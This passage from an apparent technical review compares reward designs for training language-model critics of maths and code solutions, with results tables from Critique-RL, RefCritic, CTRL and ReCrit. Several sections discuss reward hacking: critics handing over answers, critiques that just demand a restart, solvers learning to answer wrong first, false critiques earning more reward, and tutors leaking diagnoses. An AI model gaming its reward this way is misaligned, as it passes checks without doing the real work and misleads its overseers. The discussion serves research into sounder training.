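Xi and colleagues' solver was right about 66% of the time. Under the first two rewards, an unsure critic should therefore object only if an objection is at least about twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Under the third, it should object unless an objection is more than 2.6 times as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one. This fits the biases Xi and colleagues saw and resembles how Nebius' reward schemes made a critic stricter.

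As with Nebius' schemes, GRPO would cancel the 0.2 if all the critiques in each group were of the same solution. The final version of *Critique-RL* uses RLOO, a related method that subtracts the average reward of the other outputs but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### Training the verdict before the correction

Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages of 500 steps each. Stage I uses an ordinary verdict reward. Stage II pays $r_{\text{refine}}$ plus a weighted verdict reward, and penalises drift from the critic that stage I produced. (The paper gives the weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another.) The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

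| Critic | MATH, right answers | MATH, right verdicts | GSM8K, right answers | GSM8K, right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – |
| Fine-tuned on sample critiques | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Correction reward only, with PPO | 52.3 | 68.0 | 80.8 | 77.1 |
| Correction reward only, with GRPO | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Two stages | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 |

The ablations use the 3B model. These are the results on MATH:

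| Training | Right answers | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| Stage I only | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Stage II only | 47.6 | 79.7 |
| Both, without the verdict terms in stage II | 47.3 | 77.7 |
| Both, with $r_{\text{correction}}$ in stage II | 47.7 | 82.0 |
| Both | 48.6 | 82.8 |

Stage I improved the critic's verdicts by 12 points but the solver's corrected answers by less than 2. In one published example, the critic correctly rejected a solution after stage I, but its advice led the solver to another wrong answer. After stage II, its advice on the same solution led to the right answer.

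Stage II alone produced most of the gain, so combining the two rewards probably matters more than their order. With the verdict terms in place, switching to $r_{\text{correction}}$ lowered performance by less than a point. That fits the explanation above, because a verdict reward discourages the critic from objecting to correct solutions.

Removing the verdict terms from stage II hurt performance more on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems, where verdict accuracy fell from 69.9% to 61.6%. The score for corrected answers fell by 3.2 points, but that is only about eight of AQuA's 254 test questions. Xi and colleagues also report the best results from each run, which makes differences of a point or so hard to interpret.

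### *RefCritic*: accurate verdicts with superficial critiques

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote critiques, and the researchers kept about 10,000 with right verdicts for two 14B models to imitate. They tested the results on AIME25, a set of American competition problems:

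| Critic | Right verdicts | Right answers before correction | Right answers after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 51.8% | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, untrained | 71.5% | 49.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, fine-tuned | 78.9% | 49.2% | 51.4% |

The fine-tuned critics often reached the right verdict through shallow or flawed reasoning. Their advice restated the problem or pointed to an error without explaining how to fix it. The choice of fine-tuning examples probably contributed, because a critique only needed the right verdict to be selected. The critics' verdicts may also be less impressive than they look, because the Qwen solver was right only 14.4% of the time. If the test used a natural mix of its solutions, a critic that rejected everything would have been right about 86% of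 the time.

Tang and colleagues then trained the critics with GRPO and a combined reward:

$$R = v + \lambda u$$

Here v is the verdict reward. If the solution is wrong and the critic rejects it, u is the share of eight corrections that reach the right answer. Otherwise u is 0. With λ = 1, the vague critique of the pencil solution earns 1.375 and the precise one earns 1.875. A critique that approves the solution earns 0, even if the solver then finds the mistake on its own.

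Corrections are expensive to generate, so the main training run used λ = 0 for 600 steps and λ = 1 for another 300. The ablation gives these accuracies after correction for the Qwen critic:

| Training | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
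| Both rewards from the start | 19.5% | 21.4% | 54.3% |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Adding the correction reward in the last stage gained 1.3 to 2.1 points over continuing with the verdict reward alone. The verdict reward gained more, 4.6 to 7.0 points over fine-tuning. Some of that gain must come from the verdicts themselves, because the solver revises only the solutions that the critic rejects. The correction reward had no clear benefit for the DeepSeek critic, since the last stage raised accuracy on AIME25 from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered it on the other two sets.

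Tang and colleagues never removed the verdict reward. The closest evidence on the effect of removing it comes from Xi and colleagues, whose 7B critics trained with only a correction reward gave right verdicts on MATH much less often than the two-stage critic.

*RefCritic* also did well on ProcessBench without any step labels. The Qwen critic scored 68.0, up from 49.7 for the untrained model, and the DeepSeek critic scored 77.1, up from 68.8. The 7B critic of Yang and colleagues, which did use step labels, scored 65.6. For *RefCritic*, another model read each critique and solution, without the problem, and extracted the number of the step identified as wrong in the critique. The critique itself therefore had to locate the error, so these scores are better evidence about its text than a bare step number would be. But Tang and colleagues give no ProcessBench score for a critic trained with only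 the verdict reward, so the correction reward may have contributed little to these scores.

### *CTRL*: corrections to computer code

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained CTRL, a 32B critic of computer code, using only a correction reward. The reward was 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 if it didn't. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, one round of critique raised the solver's success rate from 7.9% to 11.8%.

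Compared with fine-tuning alone, adding a correction reward raised repairs from 3.5% to 4.7% of all solutions and cut spoiled answers from 3.0% to 0.9%. A correction reward can therefore improve both, unlike in the early experiments of Xi and colleagues. The average F1 score of the verdicts barely changed, from 68.6 to 69.1, so much of the gain probably came from better advice.

The critic also raised the success rate of a stronger solver, GPT-4o, from 20.6% to 23.0% on CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained model (35.4%) than with critiques from the trained one (33.4%).

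### *ReCrit*: separate rewards for repairing and spoiling

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained the solver instead of the critic, but their reward deals with the same problem. The solver answers a science question, receives a message that challenges, questions or supports its answer, and then answers again. The messages are templates with no information about the question. The reward depends on both answers:

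| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1 |
| right | right | 0.6 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.1 |
| right | wrong | −1 |

The ablation for a 9B model shows why they separated the cases. The percentages are shares of all questions, averaged over three benchmarks:

| Training | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% |
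| Reward that separates the four cases | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| The same with adjusted weights | 7.3% | 2.2% |

The final-answer reward made the solver change its answers more often without making the changes more useful. With the four-case reward and adjusted weights, the solver fixed more than three wrong answers for every right answer it spoiled.

These weights might make a critic too cautious. A right second answer earns 1.1 more than a wrong one when the first answer is wrong, and 1.6 more when the first answer is right. An unsure critic would therefore have more reason to approve than under $r_{\text{refine}}$. In GRPO, the weights matter only if a group contains different first answers, as it does in *ReCrit*.

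A solver that gets more reward for correcting a wrong answer than for keeping a right one could also learn to start with a wrong answer. *ReCrit* reduces this risk by training mainly on the second response. A separate critic can't exploit this difference in reward because it doesn't influence the first answer.

### Handing over the answer

A critique can help the solver without explaining anything. If "The answer is 152" leads to eight successes in eight attempts, it earns more reward than a precise critique that leads to seven. A critic that re-solves problems could therefore use its answer both to choose its verdict and to tell the solver what to write.

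The CTRL prompt forbids direct solutions. Tang and colleagues tell the critic not to solve the problem or reveal any answer, and they filtered their fine-tuning data to remove critiques that might give the solution away. But neither reward penalises a critic for breaking these rules. The two studies and *Critique-RL* do not report how often the trained critics revealed answers, or how well the solver did with the answers removed from the critiques.

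It isn't always clear when a critique hands over the solution. In one CodeContests problem, the solver gets a list of which neighbouring numbers in a circle are equal and must decide whether any set of numbers fits. CTRL's critique recommends a specific data structure, explains how to handle each entry in the list, and describes the final check. It contains no code but leaves the solver little to work out.

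Experiments show that AI tutors can learn to give away answers when they are rewarded for students' success. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a tutor that is rewarded when a student solves the problem. Students succeeded most often when the tutor had no penalty for leaking answers, because it gave them away. Larger penalties reduced both the leaks and the students' success. In *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a medical tutor whose reward emphasised whether students reached the right diagnosis learned to reveal it early. Critics rewarded for useful corrections have much the same incentive, so their developers should at least measure leaks.

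*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) uses a penalty that could be adapted for critics. It trains a model to rewrite questions for a solver, and penalises a rewrite that makes the reference answer much easier for another model to predict. For a critic, the penalty would compare how easily the other model predicts "152" with and without the critique. "The answer is 152" should make a huge difference, and "6 × 12 is 72" a smaller one. On easy problems, this might also penalise good critiques, because a strong model can quickly work out the answer from them.

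### Solvers that succeed without help

A solver may also find its own mistake on a second attempt, whatever the critique contains. If this happens every time, all the critiques in a GRPO group earn the same reward and the critic learns nothing from them. If it happens only sometimes, a bad critique can earn a reward by luck. Such self-correction also makes critics look more useful than they are, because these studies mostly compare corrected answers with first attempts.

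Xi and colleagues also tested their critics with a different solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. The solver's first answers were right 21.6% of the time. The critic trained with GRPO on corrections alone gave the right verdict 21.3% of the time, about the same as if it had approved everything, yet the solver's accuracy still rose by 7.4 points. With the two-stage critic, which gave the right verdict 51.1% of the time, the solver's accuracy rose by 8.8 points.

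The solver probably made most of these repairs after a critique that approved its wrong answer. It may simply have benefited from a second attempt, for example by finishing an answer it had left incomplete. Letting the solver revise its answers without a critique would show how much the critics contributed.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early study of critiques, compared revisions made with and without a critique. Those made with one seemed better only when the researchers selected the most helpful of several critiques. Xi and colleagues instead compared their critic with extra sampling. On MATH, one round of critique and correction reached 58.4%, while a vote among twelve answers from a solver trained directly with reinforcement learning reached 56.8%. The critic therefore seems to provide more than the benefit of extra attempts, although voting among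 separate answers is different from reconsidering one.

None of these studies tested a trained critic with a weaker solver, which would depend more on the critique. The stronger solvers they tested had less to gain. With Qwen2.5-72B, for example, the two-stage critic raised accuracy on a 500-problem sample of MATH by only 1.2 points.

### Retrying after any objection

A critic could also earn correction rewards by prompting the solver to start again, without giving any useful advice. Suppose a critic of code always gives the right verdict and its critique is always "Wrong, start again." The solver on CodeContests succeeds 7.9% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, new attempts at the 92.1% of solutions that failed would repair

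$$0.921 \times 0.079 \approx 0.073$$

or 7.3% of all solutions. CTRL repaired 4.7%. The problems aren't equally hard, so blind retries would repair fewer than 7.3%, perhaps far fewer. But the repair rate alone doesn't show that the content of the critiques mattered.

When a program failed every test, Xie and colleagues included a hint to ask for a fresh start in the instructions for writing the fine-tuning critique. After reinforcement learning, the revised programs were less similar to the originals than when the solver critiqued itself (0.31 instead of 0.48, where 1 means identical). Xie and colleagues think this shows that the critic recommends larger structural changes when needed, but more restarts would also lower the similarity.

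Retries are especially rewarding on multiple-choice questions. With five options, a solver that randomly switches away from a wrong answer will be right a quarter of the time. *ReCrit* shows that a solver can also improve without advice. Its full 9B system, which includes a separate model that settles the final answer, corrected 13.5% of all answers and changed 4.6% from right to wrong, even though the messages contained no information about the questions. An untrained solver gained almost nothing from the same messages, so this shortcut probably depends on how well the solver has learned to revise.

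*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) has a useful design for testing whether the content of a critique matters. It trains solvers on the same problems and corrections with three kinds of critique: the original critiques, critiques of unrelated problems, and one fixed sentence that asks for a corrected solution. On GSM8K the three solvers scored between 85.5% and 85.7%, but the base model already scored 85.3%, so that benchmark couldn't reveal a difference. The same swap would work well for testing a trained critic on harder problems. If the fixed sentence led to as many repairs as the critic's own critiques, only the critic's verdicts would have been useful.

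### Useful critiques and true ones

Xi and colleagues come closest to checking whether useful critiques are also true. They took 600 critiques that had led the solver from a wrong answer to a right one and had GPT-4o grade them using the reference solutions. GPT-4o judged the verdict correct in 96.2% of the critiques and rated 93.3% as high quality. Most of them were therefore probably sound, but about 40 led to a right answer without being rated high quality.

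The sample leaves out critiques that failed to help and critiques that objected to correct solutions, the ones most likely to contain invented errors. Xi and colleagues also didn't grade critiques from before the training, so the check can't show whether the correction reward made critiques more truthful.

One of CTRL's published critiques gives useful advice for a partly false reason. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The solver's program counts each kind and adds the totals, so it counts twice any substring that meets both conditions. The critique mentions this overlap but also claims that the program doesn't consider every substring, though the program counts every one that qualifies. The critique then recommends checking all substrings one by one, which would give the right result. A correction reward would therefore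 give this critique full credit despite the false claim.

A false critique can even get a higher reward than a true one. The false claim that 8 × 15 is 110 might lead the solver to recheck both multiplications and find the real mistake in 6 × 12. If this leads to a correct answer in four of eight attempts, the false critique gets a higher reward than the vague but true one, which succeeded in three.

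A true critique can also do harm when a flawed solution has the right answer. In the version of the pencil solution with two slips, the last step reads 182 − 40 = 152. If the critic flags only this slip and the solver corrects only that step, the answer changes from 152, which is right, to 142. All three of Xi and colleagues' rewards would then be lower than if the critic had approved every step.

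Correction rewards should still discourage many invented errors, because false advice often leads to wrong answers. They are therefore a better incentive than a verdict reward, but they need a separate check on truth, such as the meta-verifier of Shao and colleagues. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) scores a critique's validity separately from the improvement it brings. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) is stricter and penalizes its tutor for even one false statement or for handing over the solution, however much the student learns.
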